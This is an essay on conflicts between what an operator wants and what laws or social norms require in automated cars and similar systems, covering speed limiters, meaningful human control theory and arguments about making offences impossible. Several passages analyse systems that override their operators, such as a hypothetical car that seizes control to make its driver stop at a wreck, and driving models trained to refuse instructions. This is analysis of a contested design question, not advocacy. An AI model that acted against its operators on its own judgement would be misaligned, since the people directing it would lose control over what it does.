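# Conflicts between what an operator wants and what law or society requires in autonomous systems

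## Background: operators, norms and safeguards

A conflict between an operator and an automated system arises when the person using the system wants one thing and a law or widely shared social standard requires another. Such conflicts occur in cars, cockpits and hospitals, and in conversations with AI assistants. For example, some cars have intelligent speed assistance, which detects the speed limit and reacts when the driver exceeds it. Suppose a driver who is late accelerates past 50 km/h on a road with that limit. The car's camera has detected the speed limit sign, so the pedal stiffens under her foot or the engine stops delivering more power. She can ease off, but European Union rules also allow her to override the system by pressing harder.

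The driver here is the *operator*, the person using or directing the system at the moment. A pilot, a clinician using a diagnostic tool and the user of an AI assistant are also operators. The speed limit is the *norm*, a legal rule or widely shared social standard that applies to the operator regardless of what he or she wants. The stiffening pedal is a *safeguard*, a function that warns, resists, limits or refuses to keep behaviour within a norm or a safety limit. The harder push is an *override*. The term applies in both directions, since a driver can override a speed limiter by pressing the pedal harder, and an emergency system can override a driver by braking while her foot is still on the accelerator.

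The operator is one of several parties involved. Legislators write the norm, and a manufacturer builds the safeguard. In the European Union's AI Act, the manufacturer corresponds to the *provider*, which develops a system and places it on the market, and the operator to the *deployer*, which uses it under its own authority. There may also be an *overseer*, a person who monitors the system and intervenes, such as someone in a control room watching a fleet of driverless shuttles. The overseer may be someone other than the operator.

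A safeguard can act on a wrong reading of the norm. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which sets the technical requirements for speed assistance, therefore distinguishes the "applicable" speed limit from the "perceived" one. The applicable limit is the legal maximum for the road, and the perceived limit is the value that the car's equipment obtains from signs, roadside signals or map data. The two may differ when snow covers a sign, and the driver remains responsible for obeying the applicable limit.

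### Forms of safeguard

Safeguards differ in how much they leave to the operator. The table runs from the weakest form to the strongest.

| Form | What the car does | What the driver can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Shows the detected limit on the dashboard | Drive at any speed |
| Warn | Flashes, sounds a tone or vibrates the pedal above the limit | Drive at any speed, with some annoyance |
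| Resist | Pushes back against the foot | Drive at any speed, with more effort |
| Limit, with an override | Cuts engine power at the limit | Exceed the limit after a deliberate act, such as a harder push |
| Limit, without an override | Holds the car to the limit whatever the driver does with the pedal | Choose a speed within the limit |
| Act against the operator's command | Steers, brakes or stops while the driver commands something else | Nothing during the intervention, unless the designers have left an override |

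The EU rules on speed assistance cover every form in the table down to the limit with an override, and the European Commission has described the driver of a car with such a system as "always in full control of the driving speed". The boundaries between the forms are partly a matter of convention. For example, the regulation classes a stiffer pedal as a kind of warning, but the table lists it as resistance because it changes the force the driver needs to apply.

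A *fixed limit* is one that the operator cannot override. A *screened override* falls between a fixed limit and an unconditional override, because the operator can use it only by making extra effort, stating a reason, getting a second person's consent or accepting a later review. The same terms apply to other systems, such as AI assistants. If an assistant declines a request but helps once the user has explained a legitimate purpose, its refusal is a limit with a screened override. If no explanation would change the answer, the refusal is a fixed limit.

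A safeguard that intervenes forcefully can leave the operator more control than a milder one that the operator cannot override. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the example of collision avoidance systems that make an aircraft swerve away from another. The default policy in a split-second emergency is to defer to the system, but the pilot can override it, and policies set out when the pilot should do so, for example when the other aircraft's pilot has obviously overridden their own system.

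Resistance also has drawbacks, which researchers have begun to measure. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, had 24 drivers overtake slower traffic on a rural road in a simulator. In one mode the driver and the automation steered together, each responding to the other's force on the wheel. In the other, the driver gained sole control by pushing the wheel with more than a small threshold force. During every automated run the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and only the driver could prevent a crash. The more the two steering forces opposed each other, the less the drivers felt that the car understood their intentions. In their comments, drivers linked resistance to a loss of control and spoke well of gentle guidance that matched what they meant to do. The participants were young people from one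 Dutch university, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary. The experiment also reverses the speeding case, because the drivers were right and the automation was wrong.

### Meaningful human control

The theory of *meaningful human control* addresses whether people are still in charge of a system that can resist or overrule its operator. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, in which many governments and campaigners agreed that humans should keep such control over lethal force but had no detailed account of what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, based an account on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that a person is responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. They extended these requirements to machines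 as two conditions, tracking and tracing. A system that meets both may still serve bad ends, because the conditions concern control, and a commander can be fully in control of an unlawful attack.

*Tracking* requires that a system's behaviour respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare it to the mercury in a thermometer, which moves with the temperature but not with humidity alone. A car tracks a driver's intention to brake if it slows when she wants it to and would have kept going if she had wanted that. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the relevant people can include designers or legislators as well as the driver, so a car that keeps to the speed limit when the driver wants to go faster is not out of human control for that reason alone.

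*Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and appreciates their own responsibility for what it does. A drunk driver's responsibility similarly traces back to his decision to drink when he knew he would drive, even though he may have been incapable of responsible choice when he crashed. With an automated car, there may be no one who meets both requirements. The manufacturer may know the system's limits but pass responsibility to the driver through the terms and conditions, while the driver accepts the responsibility but overestimates the car.

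Reasons also differ in how close they are to an action, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) arrange them on this scale in *Meaningful human control as reason‑responsiveness*. For example, a driver steers right to leave the motorway. She is going home because she wants an early night before work. Her intention to steer is a *proximal* reason. The plans behind it are more *distal*, as they are more complex and usually further from the action in time. Laws and values are more distal still, and they typically belong to governments or to society at large.

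The scale helps to explain a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance feature, hit a lorry crossing the road. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio observe that the car responded to proximal reasons, since it would have slowed if the driver had braked in time, but not to his more distal plan of arriving safely. Its sensors missed the lorry, and the system had no way to recognise that he was in no position to step in, or to stop the car at the roadside. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can mean more human control.

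The scale orders reasons by distance but doesn't settle which have more authority. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sketch a two-rule procedure that lets distal reasons prevail, but they offer it as one policy among several. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) likewise treats the choice of relevant people and reasons as a decision for society that nobody can standardise once and for all.

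### Three kinds of conflict

The driver on the 50 km/h road could be in any of three situations, and the pedal sensor would measure the same force in each.

A driver's wish to go faster on an icy road conflicts with her own wider plan if she wants above all to get home unhurt. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate this kind of conflict with a fictional driver, Lucy, who dislikes her car's autopilot and drives herself home through dense fog. When the car detects a wreck in her lane that she has not seen, it cuts the engine and swerves gently around it. This overrides Lucy's command to drive straight on but serves her plan to get home. An operator may also request this kind of safeguard in advance. The European Commission's regulation, for example, allows a driver to choose a setting in which only pressing the pedal to the floor overrides the speed limiter.

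Suppose the road is dry, the driver would be safe enough at 70, and children are walking along the verge. The speed limit protects the children, and the driver's own plans may give her no reason to obey it. Here the operator's wish conflicts with a norm that protects other people. In the companion story to Lucy's, John reaches the same wreck on autopilot. He knows he has a duty to stop and help, but he does not feel like it. When the car slows, he grabs the wheel and accelerates. The wheel goes loose, the pedals stop working, and the car pulls over while a recorded voice tells him to put on his safety vest and offer help. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio add that they are not advocating cars of this sort.

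In both stories a distal reason displaces a proximal one, but the stories differ in whose reason it is. Lucy could accept the swerve on the basis of her own aims. The car overrode both John's push on the pedal and his plan to go home, so anyone defending what it did has to appeal to the needs of the people in the wreck.

In the last variant, the driver has a badly injured passenger beside her. The speed limit now conflicts with the duty to get help, and these two norms would conflict even if she had no wish to hurry. Less dramatic versions occur in ordinary traffic. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated car behind a cyclist who is riding at 5 km/h on an empty road whose markings forbid overtaking. The driver's impatience is a wish that conflicts with a norm, the road marking. But a car that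 stays close behind for a long time also makes the cyclist uneasy, and giving the cyclist a wide berth means crossing the line. The traffic rule therefore also conflicts with a standard of consideration for vulnerable road users.

Suryana and colleagues scored four possible paths by how well each served a policymaker, the driver and the cyclist, then combined the scores using adjustable weights. The combined score falls to zero if any of the three parties has zero weight. With equal weights, overtaking with a small gap scored best and waiting behind the cyclist scored worst, but different weights changed the order. Waiting scored poorly partly because they modelled the cyclist's score as dropping the longer the car follows closely. Someone who thought a close pass much worse than a long wait would have chosen different scoring functions and might have got a different ranking.

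### Overriding a safeguard and stopping a system

An operator who overrides a safeguard sets aside one intervention but leaves the safeguard in place. When a driver overrides a speed limiter, it stops intervening and later resumes, for instance once the car has slowed to the limit. If the driver switches the limiter off, it stays off until someone turns it on again or restarts the car. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, thought drivers could easily confuse the two. It asked the European Commission to require a sequence of actions for switching off, so that drivers would notice the difference.

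Stopping a system goes further than switching off a safeguard, because it ends the activity itself. A driver who turns off a speed limiter can keep driving with more freedom than before, whereas stopping an automated car ends the journey. The motives may also differ. A speeding driver objects to a safeguard that enforces a norm, but an overseer may want to stop a car that is following every rule because she has seen floodwater ahead that its programming does not cover. Stopping is not always the cautious choice, since a car that halts in the middle lane of a motorway is in more danger than one that halts on the hard shoulder.

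### Questions for a designer or judge

Anyone designing such an arrangement, or judging one after something has gone wrong, faces several questions. They come in roughly this order because each answer narrows the later questions.

1. Whose reasons are in conflict, and is the operator's wish up against his or her own plan, against a norm that protects others, or is one norm up against another?
2. Which of those reasons should take priority?
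3. If the operator's wish should give way, may a machine enforce that on the spot, and who may impose the limit: a legislature, the manufacturer, or the organisation that deploys the system?
4. How strong should the safeguard be, given how often it will misread the situation?
5. Should the operator keep an override, and what should using it cost?
6. Who else may intervene, and who may stop the system altogether?
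7. Who answers for the result, morally and in law, when a person has overridden the safeguard, or when the safeguard has overridden the person?

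## Choosing which reasons take priority

Whoever designs a safeguard has to decide which reasons it will serve when they conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose a procedure that needs only a reason's position on the scale from proximal to distal. It has two rules:

1. Respond to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Among the reasons that pass the first rule, respond to the most proximal.

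The second rule is needed because distal reasons, such as a driver's plan to get home, are too general to determine how the car should steer at each moment. The car therefore follows the driver's steering as long as it is consistent with her plan.

On Lucy's drive through the fog, her wish to steer at first conflicts with no more distal reason, so the car lets her drive, even if the autopilot would be safer. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio note that a regulation banning manual driving as unsafe would change the result, because it would be more distal than her preference. At the wreck, her intention to carry straight on conflicts with her plan to get home safely, so the first rule removes that intention and the car swerves. After the car passes the wreck, the conflict is over and Lucy has control again.

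John's most distal reason is his legal duty to help. It conflicts with his push on the accelerator and his plan to go home, so the first rule removes both.

Read literally, the first rule wrongly lets a reason be eliminated by one that has itself been eliminated. Suppose a driver would like to take the coast road but plans to be home by nine, which would now mean driving at 80 km/h where the limit is 50. Her plan drops out because it conflicts with the speed limit. Her wish for the coast road drops out too, because the detour takes longer and so conflicts with her plan. The remedy is to start with the most distal reason and compare each nearer one only with those that have survived. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, adopt a later rule that works in roughly this way.

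Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer the two rules only as an example. They acknowledge that this example puts safety and social rules ahead of individual freedom, and that a different policy could give users more control. They also expect reasonable people to disagree about which reasons a given system should track.

### The drive to hospital

In the earlier example, a driver with a badly injured passenger presses the accelerator to reach 70 km/h on a 50 km/h road. The first rule removes this request because it conflicts with the speed limit. Her plan to reach the hospital remains, because it is possible at 50, so the car takes her there at that speed. This is probably the wrong answer if the passenger is bleeding heavily.

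A reason's distance from the action does not determine how much priority it should have, because the scale mainly measures time and complexity. Suppose the driver had planned for a year to take a job abroad and was on her way to the airport when her passenger collapsed. Her intention to turn towards the hospital is a minute old and far simpler than her plan to emigrate. If only her own reasons counted, the procedure would keep her on the road to the airport. Even if a duty to save life is more distal than both, it matters because someone may die, and it would matter just as much if it were closer to the action.

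Mecacci and colleagues in effect concede that proximity alone does not settle which reasons take priority. They rank pedestrians and cyclists separately from people in vehicles, although they consider the two groups similarly close to the action, and they describe this as a normative decision that no measure of proximity reflects. There is some evidence that proximity indicates who is likely to hold which reasons. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) links reasons about manoeuvres and vehicle handling more closely to people near the vehicle, such as its occupants and other road users. That helps a designer identify whose reasons are relevant to a decision, but ranking the authority of those reasons needs a separate argument.

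**Distal norms can conflict with each other.** The duty to help that stopped John also applies to the hospital driver, but here it conflicts with the speed limit. The car should let her speed if the duty is the more distal norm, and hold her back if the limit is. The scale may not settle which is more distal, because its inventors do not define it exactly, as *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) observes. If the two norms are equally distal, the first rule removes both actions and leaves the car no option, because pressing the pedal conflicts with the limit and easing off conflicts with the duty. A formal ranking of the norms would resolve this, but it would have to be based on something other than distance.

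Laws contain exceptions. Mecacci and colleagues set out three conditions under which a human driver may justifiably break a traffic rule. The breach must be necessary to avoid a substantial risk, with no lawful means reasonably available. It must be proportionate, meaning no more serious than avoiding the risk requires. And the driver must be accountable, meaning able and willing to explain the decision to an institution that can punish her if it finds her reasons poor. A driver speeding to get a passenger to hospital would have to ask whether an ambulance could reach the passenger sooner, whether 70 would be enough when she is tempted to do 110, and whether she would defend her decision in court.

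Legal systems may differ on whether they accept such a defence. Where the law treats the breach as justified, her wish to speed conflicts with the posted limit but not with the law as a whole. A car that treats the posted limit as the whole law will detect a conflict that does not exist. The procedure can't correct this error, because it takes the list of norms as given.

**The operator has no protected sphere of choice.** Suppose the passenger is conscious, understands the danger and wants to go home. If society values health and the car follows that value, the car overrides his plan. Under the procedure, people are free to choose only where no more distal norm applies, and a new norm can reduce that freedom even in personal matters. A defender could add respect for autonomy as a distal value, but it would then conflict with health, and the procedure handles conflicts between distal values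 badly.

### Other orders of priority

The opposite policy puts the operator first. It gives the hospital driver what she needs, because the car speeds up when she presses the pedal. It also lets John drive past the wreck, and the car would respond the same way to a driver who is merely late for work.

Mecacci and colleagues look for a middle course, using a zebra crossing as their example. They arrange the people involved in four levels, from lowest to highest: pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, drivers and passengers, vehicle designers, and the authorities that govern the road. The system responds to the lowest level whose reasons are compatible with those above it. When a pedestrian crosses lawfully, the cars stop, and the system takes control from any driver who tries to keep going. If a pedestrian loiters on the crossing to hold up automated cars, priority passes to the people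 in the cars. They may honk or steer carefully around the pedestrian, whom the limits set at the higher levels still protect from harm.

This arrangement is meant to preserve freedom, and Mecacci and colleagues suggest that it could allow some speeding where safety is less at risk. But road users' reasons take priority only when they don't conflict with those of a higher level, including the government's. The hospital driver therefore benefits only if the authorities have already allowed for cases like hers.

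Another option is to reserve certain choices for the operator and keep the system from judging them. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, imagines a gambling addict who tells his car to take him to a casino so he can gamble away his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but Kozlovski doubts that the car should refuse. He discusses a proposal by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues for a *moral operational design domain*. An ordinary operational design domain lists the conditions in which a driving system is built to work, such as motorways in daylight. The moral version also limits which reasons the system considers. It might bar the car from driving over lawns except in an emergency, and from evaluating the passenger's choice of destination.

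A reserved sphere of this kind protects the gambler's trip and the injured passenger's wish to go home. Whether anyone may overrule such people for their own good is a separate question about coercion. The sphere gives less protection to the hospital driver. Nobody disputes her destination, but her speed affects everyone else on the road, so it is hard to treat as her choice alone.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered a different account of how rules work. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio cite him for the idea that norms, like plans, organise a person's nearer intentions. Raz also held that a valid rule gives people an *exclusionary reason*, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Suppose a driver is late for an important meeting and the road is nearly empty. On Raz's account, she can regret missing the meeting, but she may not treat it as a ground for speeding, even if on this occasion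 the benefit would exceed the risk. If the speed limit were only one consideration to weigh against others, a sufficiently important meeting would outweigh it. Part of the point of a rule is that drivers do not repeat this calculation on every trip.

An exclusionary reason has a limited scope. A speed limit could exclude hurry and convenience but not a threat to someone's life. The hospital driver could then weigh her passenger's injury against the danger to other people, while the late driver could not weigh her meeting at all. Scope separates the two cases better than distance does. Under the two-rule procedure, the speed limit defeats every nearer reason that conflicts with it. On Raz's account, it defeats only the reasons within its scope, and only if the limit is valid.

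Someone has to decide which reasons a rule excludes. A speed limit sign shows a number but doesn't list them. Legislators could settle part of this by writing exceptions into the law, and courts could settle more case by case. A manufacturer that decided for itself would be taking over some of their work. Mecacci and colleagues raise this worry about cars that imitate the way people commonly break traffic rules.

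### Wants, beliefs and good reasons

The policies above rank reasons, but "reason" has two meanings, which Veluwenkamp distinguishes as *motivating* and *normative*. On the account he uses, a motivating reason is a mental state, a belief combined with a desire, that leads someone to act. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. His example is Alida, who takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. Even if she is right about the weather, she could be mistaken about what it gives her reason to do.

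The driver in the hospital case could also be mistaken. She speeds to save a passenger she believes is dying. If he has only fainted and is already recovering, the fact that would have justified her speed is missing.

Veluwenkamp argues that motivating and normative reasons both occur at every point on the proximity scale, so proximal reasons can't be equated with motivating ones or distal reasons with normative ones. A driver can be wrong about whether turning right will take her off the motorway, as well as about what will further her career. A designer therefore can't use the proximity scale to judge whether a plan is a good one.

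Veluwenkamp's argument that systems should track normative reasons starts from the theory of responsibility behind meaningful human control, which holds that people control their actions when they can recognise good reasons and act on them. A drug addict with irresistible cravings acts on her desire for the drug and her belief that taking it will satisfy her, which are motivating reasons. But she cannot respond to normative reasons, the facts that count in favour of stopping. If control meant following motivating reasons, she would have it, so it must mean responding to normative ones. He concludes that a system's behaviour should vary with the reasons people have, which may differ from their reasoning.

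On this view, the car that swerved around the wreck was tracking a reason Lucy had without knowing it. The view is harder to apply when nobody is sure of the facts. The passenger's true condition is available to the driver and the car only through someone's judgement, so a designer who accepts the argument still has to decide whose judgement the system should trust. Another problem is that a car that tracked only good reasons would refuse to take Kozlovski's gambler to the casino, and Kozlovski thinks that ignoring what people actually want is sometimes wrong.

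Veluwenkamp also finds a tension within the theory. Its proponents use tracking to help identify who is responsible, on the principle that the people whose reasons a system follows control it. But some moral theories hold that all normative reasons are *agent-neutral*, meaning that a reason for one person is a reason for anyone. Classical utilitarianism, for example, gives everybody the same aim of maximising happiness. If it is true, the passenger's injury is as much a reason for the engineer and the legislator as for the driver. No reasons belong to the driver in particular, so finding that the car responded to the injury does not show who controlled it.

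He considers three responses. Proponents could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, but this would contradict many moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but they would lose the support of the theory of responsibility. The third response, which he prefers, is to let tracking determine only how the system should behave and leave responsibility to the tracing condition. The debate has since moved beyond cars, and *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) restates both of his points in an account of how people should oversee AI agents.

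His preferred solution helps with setting priorities because a designer can ask which considerations are good ones in a situation without first assigning each to an owner. But the operator's reasons no longer carry special weight just for being hers, so anyone who wants to protect her choices has to argue for that protection separately.

### When reasons single out no best action

Even a complete list of good reasons may make more than one option acceptable without settling which to choose. Kozlovski calls this *reasons underdetermination* and illustrates it with Raz's example of a person choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither career has to be better than the other, but they are not exactly equal either. If they were, a small rise in lawyers' pay would decide the matter, and for many people it would not.

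Kozlovski argues that the proximity scale does not allow for such cases. If each reason had a numerical proximity value, a system could always calculate which one takes priority, but scoring them this way would assume a common unit that may not exist. He gives the example of an officer deciding how to respond to soldiers who have mutinied over unpaid wages and poor conditions. Commanders in that position have sometimes negotiated and sometimes ordered executions. The officer has to balance justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation, and more data or computing power would not reveal a single correct response.

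This criticism is partly unfair to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who say that only the relative position of reasons on their scale matters. Reasons can be ordered without a unit of measurement, just as runners can be placed first, second and third without being timed. But the underlying objection still holds, because if two options are both acceptable on their merits, choosing the one with the more distal reason behind it does not identify the better one. The same applies to the weighted scores that Suryana and colleagues gave to an automated car's possible paths around a cyclist, since the weights guarantee a ranking whether or not the reasons support one.

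Kozlovski describes two responses from the philosophical literature but leaves open how to build either into a system. The first is to make the comparison more precise by choosing one of several legitimate interpretations of it. For instance, a designer might decide that "best hospital" means the nearest one with a surgeon on duty. The second comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who holds that a person facing such a choice can create a new reason for one option by committing to it.

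Chang's response also supports a protected sphere. If reasons leave open whether the injured passenger should go to a nearby clinic or a distant specialist unit, the choice is his to make by commitment, and a system that calculated the answer for him would take that choice away. Reasons probably also leave open whether the speed limit on a given road should be 45 or 50, but drivers share the road and need a single limit, so a legislature has to choose for all of them. Raz's account explains why that limit can bind a driver who would reasonably have preferred the other one.

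### Recognising a conflict

All these policies assume that something in the system can recognise when reasons conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio considered the objection that this requires an understanding of meaning that machines might not have in the near future. They replied that the whole system has to track reasons, including people, roads and laws as well as the car, and that its designers can build responsiveness into any of these. Mecacci and colleagues repeated the reply in 2023, adding that physical constraints and a well-arranged environment could achieve much without human-level AI. They also conceded that the artificial parts of their scheme would have to detect when someone had stopped responding to other people's reasons, and left open how far this was technically possible.

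The reply works for conflicts that designers can foresee. A kerb, for example, keeps cars off the pavement without recognising anyone's intentions. The reply works less well for John's car, which has to identify an accident, infer that people may need help and notice that John is trying to leave.

By 2026, machines could do some of the work of choosing which reasons take priority, but not reliably. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that process both images and text would overtake a slow cyclist when this meant disregarding the road markings. Each model received an image and a written description of the situation, with or without a statement of 13 kinds of human reason, including safety, legality, comfort and fairness. In earlier research, most experts on automated vehicles had recommended overtaking. The statement of reasons moved the models' decisions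 towards the experts' answer, but the models responded more to some circumstances than to others.

The experiment is weaker evidence of recognition than it may appear. Suryana and colleagues first selected the model and prompting method that most often reproduced the experts' answer, so some of the agreement comes from that selection. The prompt also stated many of the relevant facts, such as how long the car had been following the cyclist. However, they tested only models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, excluding newer ones because of cost and access, so the results may understate what current models can do.

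*SafeDriveVLA* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that drive the car themselves and accept spoken-style instructions such as "turn right at the next intersection". Older automated cars passed such commands through a separate planner, whose rules checked them against traffic lights and pedestrians. The newer models have no such planner and must learn from data when to disobey. When Xie and colleagues gave unsafe instructions at critical moments in a simulator, existing models did much worse. Their own model first decides whether to carry out an instruction, follow it cautiously or override it, partly by predicting what strict obedience would lead to. On a test of 150 routes, it had 38 collisions, compared with 60 for the best version of an earlier model. The Chinese carmaker Li Auto has already put a model of this general type in customers' cars.

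Other researchers write the norms out explicitly. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (2026) translates selected provisions of the UK Highway Code on speed, following distance and priority into formal logic and rewards a driving model for complying with them. This improved compliance with the encoded rules, but it does not mean the model has learned when breaking a rule is justified, which is what the hospital driver needs.

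The 2019 objection is therefore somewhat weaker now. Machines can detect many physical dangers and breaches of explicit rules, and stated reasons can change their decisions. But the hospital case depends on how badly the passenger is hurt and whether an ambulance could come sooner. The driver can judge the injury better than the car can, and a phone call may settle the question about the ambulance. A pedal that lets the driver override the car by pushing harder relies on her judgement instead of the car's, but a driver who is late for work can override the car just as easily.

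## Judging when a person may be overruled

Even when a norm deserves priority over an operator's wish, a machine may not be entitled to enforce it on the spot. Legislators usually forbid an act and set penalties for people who do it anyway. A driver who is late for work can still break the speed limit, and she pays a fine if the police catch her. If the car enforces the limit without exception, neither she nor a driver with a badly injured passenger can speed.

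In *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, Rich (2013) uses the term *impossibility structure* for a government measure that aims to make a crime practically impossible. Rich distinguishes such measures from ordinary law enforcement in three ways. First, the government imposes them, so a householder's own door locks don't count. Second, they block the act itself. A camera at a traffic light catches drivers who run the red, whereas a device that brakes the car stops them from doing it. Third, they apply to everybody, even though no court has found that any particular person is likely to offend.

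Preventing an offence needs less justification than punishing it in one respect, because prevention spares people arrest, trial and prison. It needs more in other respects, because police officers, prosecutors and judges can make allowances for an emergency or a badly written rule, while a fixed limit has only the exceptions its designers planned.

### The case for making a violation impossible

The main argument for a fixed limit is that it prevents harm to other people. In *The Moral Case for Intelligent Speed Adaptation*, Smids (2018) argues for this reason that all cars should have speed assistance that warns drivers and limits their speed. Drivers often speed, which imposes unacceptable risks on other road users. Those risks justify making speeding an offence, and Smids argues that they also justify a device that prevents it. Pedestrians and cyclists stand to gain most, since they are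 exposed to fast cars and pose little danger to others.

A justification for punishing an offence does not always justify preventing it. Rich gives the example of a government that filters all internet traffic to stop people from sharing child sexual abuse images. Nobody has a right to share them, but any filter would also block some lawful material, and American courts strongly disfavour measures that stop speech in advance. Smids's argument therefore also needs the premise that preventing the offence sacrifices little of value. This is plausible for speeding, because a correctly working speed limiter still lets a law-abiding driver do everything she was going to do.

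A second argument is that nobody has a right to break a justified rule. American courts recognise no right to commit crime, so Rich thinks that a person who complained of being unable to commit one would almost certainly lose. Public opinion is less settled, since many people feel that drivers deserve a "sporting chance" of getting away with minor offences, and some jurisdictions have banned speed traps or red-light cameras. Rich suggests that citizens may put up with certain laws because they expect patchy enforcement. That expectation gives legislators a reason to review a rule before they enforce it perfectly, though it doesn't create a right to speed. For example, a 30 km/h limit that the police apply only to people doing 45 is in practice a different rule from one that a car applies at 31.

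Fixed limits also apply equally. Police officers choose whom to stop, prosecutors choose whom to charge, and race or personal dislike can influence both. A speed limiter acts on the car's speed and has no information about the driver's race. In practice this equality takes years to achieve, because a rule for new cars leaves people with older ones able to speed.

Finally, prevention reduces the need for punishment. Rich put the average cost of keeping someone in an American prison at a little under $24,000 a year, and prisoners lose jobs and prospects while their families suffer. If drivers can't commit an offence, the police also have less reason to stop innocent people in search of it. But some offenders, probably the most determined, will defeat any device, and they run little risk of being caught if the police have moved on to other crimes. Rich concludes that the act must remain a crime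 even after a device has made it nearly impossible.

### Emergencies

Breaking a rule sometimes prevents a greater harm. Rich mentions a driver who speeds to get an injured person to hospital and a captain who enters an embargoed port to escape a storm. The law usually deals with such cases afterwards, when a prosecutor decides not to charge the person or a court accepts a defence of necessity. Neither decision can help if a device has already prevented the act.

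Designers can build in an exception, but people will use it when they shouldn't. Rich discusses a detector that prevents drunk people from driving. A husband is over the alcohol limit, his wife has gone into labour, and nobody else can drive. An emergency bypass would help them, but it would also be available to every drunk driver who thinks his journey is urgent, and alcohol impairs the judgement that the bypass relies on. Rich adds that the husband might stay sober in the last weeks of the pregnancy if he knew the detector had no bypass. He does not consider these arguments conclusive.

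The reasons for overruling a driver are weaker for speeding than for drunk driving. A husband who expects to drive his wife to hospital to give birth can avoid drinking beforehand, but a driver can't prepare for a passenger's sudden haemorrhage. The speeding driver is also probably sober and better able to judge whether the emergency is real.

Smids considers a related objection, that a speed limiter introduces some new risk for the driver. Someone who is halfway past a lorry when a car comes towards her might want extra speed to finish overtaking. Smids answers that drivers should accept such risks because doing so reduces the danger that driving poses to everybody else to an acceptable level. This is a fair answer to a person who chose to drive and to overtake, but a weaker one for an injured child in the back seat, who imposed no risk on anyone. A defender of fixed limits then has to argue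 that such emergencies are rare and that an ambulance will usually do, or else allow an override.

### Mistaken and unjust rules

People sometimes correct a bad law by breaking it. Mildred and Richard Loving challenged Virginia's ban on interracial marriage after the state convicted them under it, and in 1967 the Supreme Court struck the ban down. Rich gives two later examples: a man who burned a flag, and two men whom Texas convicted for having sex with each other. In each case a conviction brought the law before the court. If the state had been able to make the conduct impossible, there would have been no conviction to appeal.

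Prevention may also hide a law from the people it affects. A trial is public, and newspapers can report it, but a person may not notice when a device narrows their options, or may not realise that the government is responsible. Rich fears that laws enforced this way could stop keeping up with social attitudes.

How much this matters depends on the rule. Rich does not think drunk-driving laws can be attacked as fundamentally unjust in the way the ban on interracial marriage could. The same is true of most speed limits, and drivers who exceed them are seldom protesting. A driver who feels her car lose power at 50 km/h also knows that something has restrained her, and she can complain to her representative. The danger is greater with a web filter that omits a page without telling the user.

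A speed limit can still be mistaken without being unjust, as when a council sets 50 on a road where 70 would be safe. Rich points out that a speed limit is only a rough proxy for dangerous driving, so it always deters some people who could have gone faster safely, and a device that enforces it perfectly multiplies that effect. While drivers can disobey, the council has some evidence that a limit or the road itself is wrong when nearly everyone ignores the limit. Fixed limiters would remove that evidence, so the council would have to replace it, for example by reviewing limits regularly and investigating complaints.

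### The loss of a choice to comply

Another objection is that people ought to have the chance to do right by choice. Brownsword (2006), in *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?*, introduces it through Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, in which the state uses aversion therapy to make a violent teenager harmless. The prison chaplain objects that the boy now has no real choice. Brownsword, a legal scholar, has since written a good deal about *technological management*, which regulates people through the design of things and places instead of through rules they can follow or break. SCL's *Regulating Technologies*, a report of one of his lectures, summarises the concern that as technology squeezes out free choice, people act more from prudence than from morality, and no longer do the right thing for the right reason.

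This objection would also count against punishment. A driver who brakes for a speed camera and accelerates after it is trying to avoid a fine. If her motive is what matters, fines were already a problem before limiters. The objection would count against ordinary physical barriers too. A locked front door deprives passers-by of the chance to respect the owner's property when they could have walked in, but few people would consider that a reason to leave it open.

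The comparison with Alex also exaggerates what a speed limiter does. The therapy changed Alex's responses to violence, so that even the thought of it made him ill. A limiter restricts only the car's speed and leaves the driver's desires and opinions unchanged. Rich made a similar distinction in an article for *The New York Times*, quoted in Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times*. He regards perfect prevention as permissible for strict-liability crimes, which people can commit whatever their state of mind. For most other offences, he thinks the threat to freedom of thought is too great, because a system that prevents them has to take people's intentions into account. Speeding is usually a strict-liability offence, and a limiter can prevent it without any information about why the driver wants to go faster.

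Smids concedes that a speed limiter somewhat reduces drivers' opportunities for moral agency and self-restraint, but considers the loss defensible. The loss is small, because the driver still decides whether to follow too closely, look at her phone or let a cyclist go first. It also has to be weighed against deaths and injuries among people who had no say in how fast she drove.

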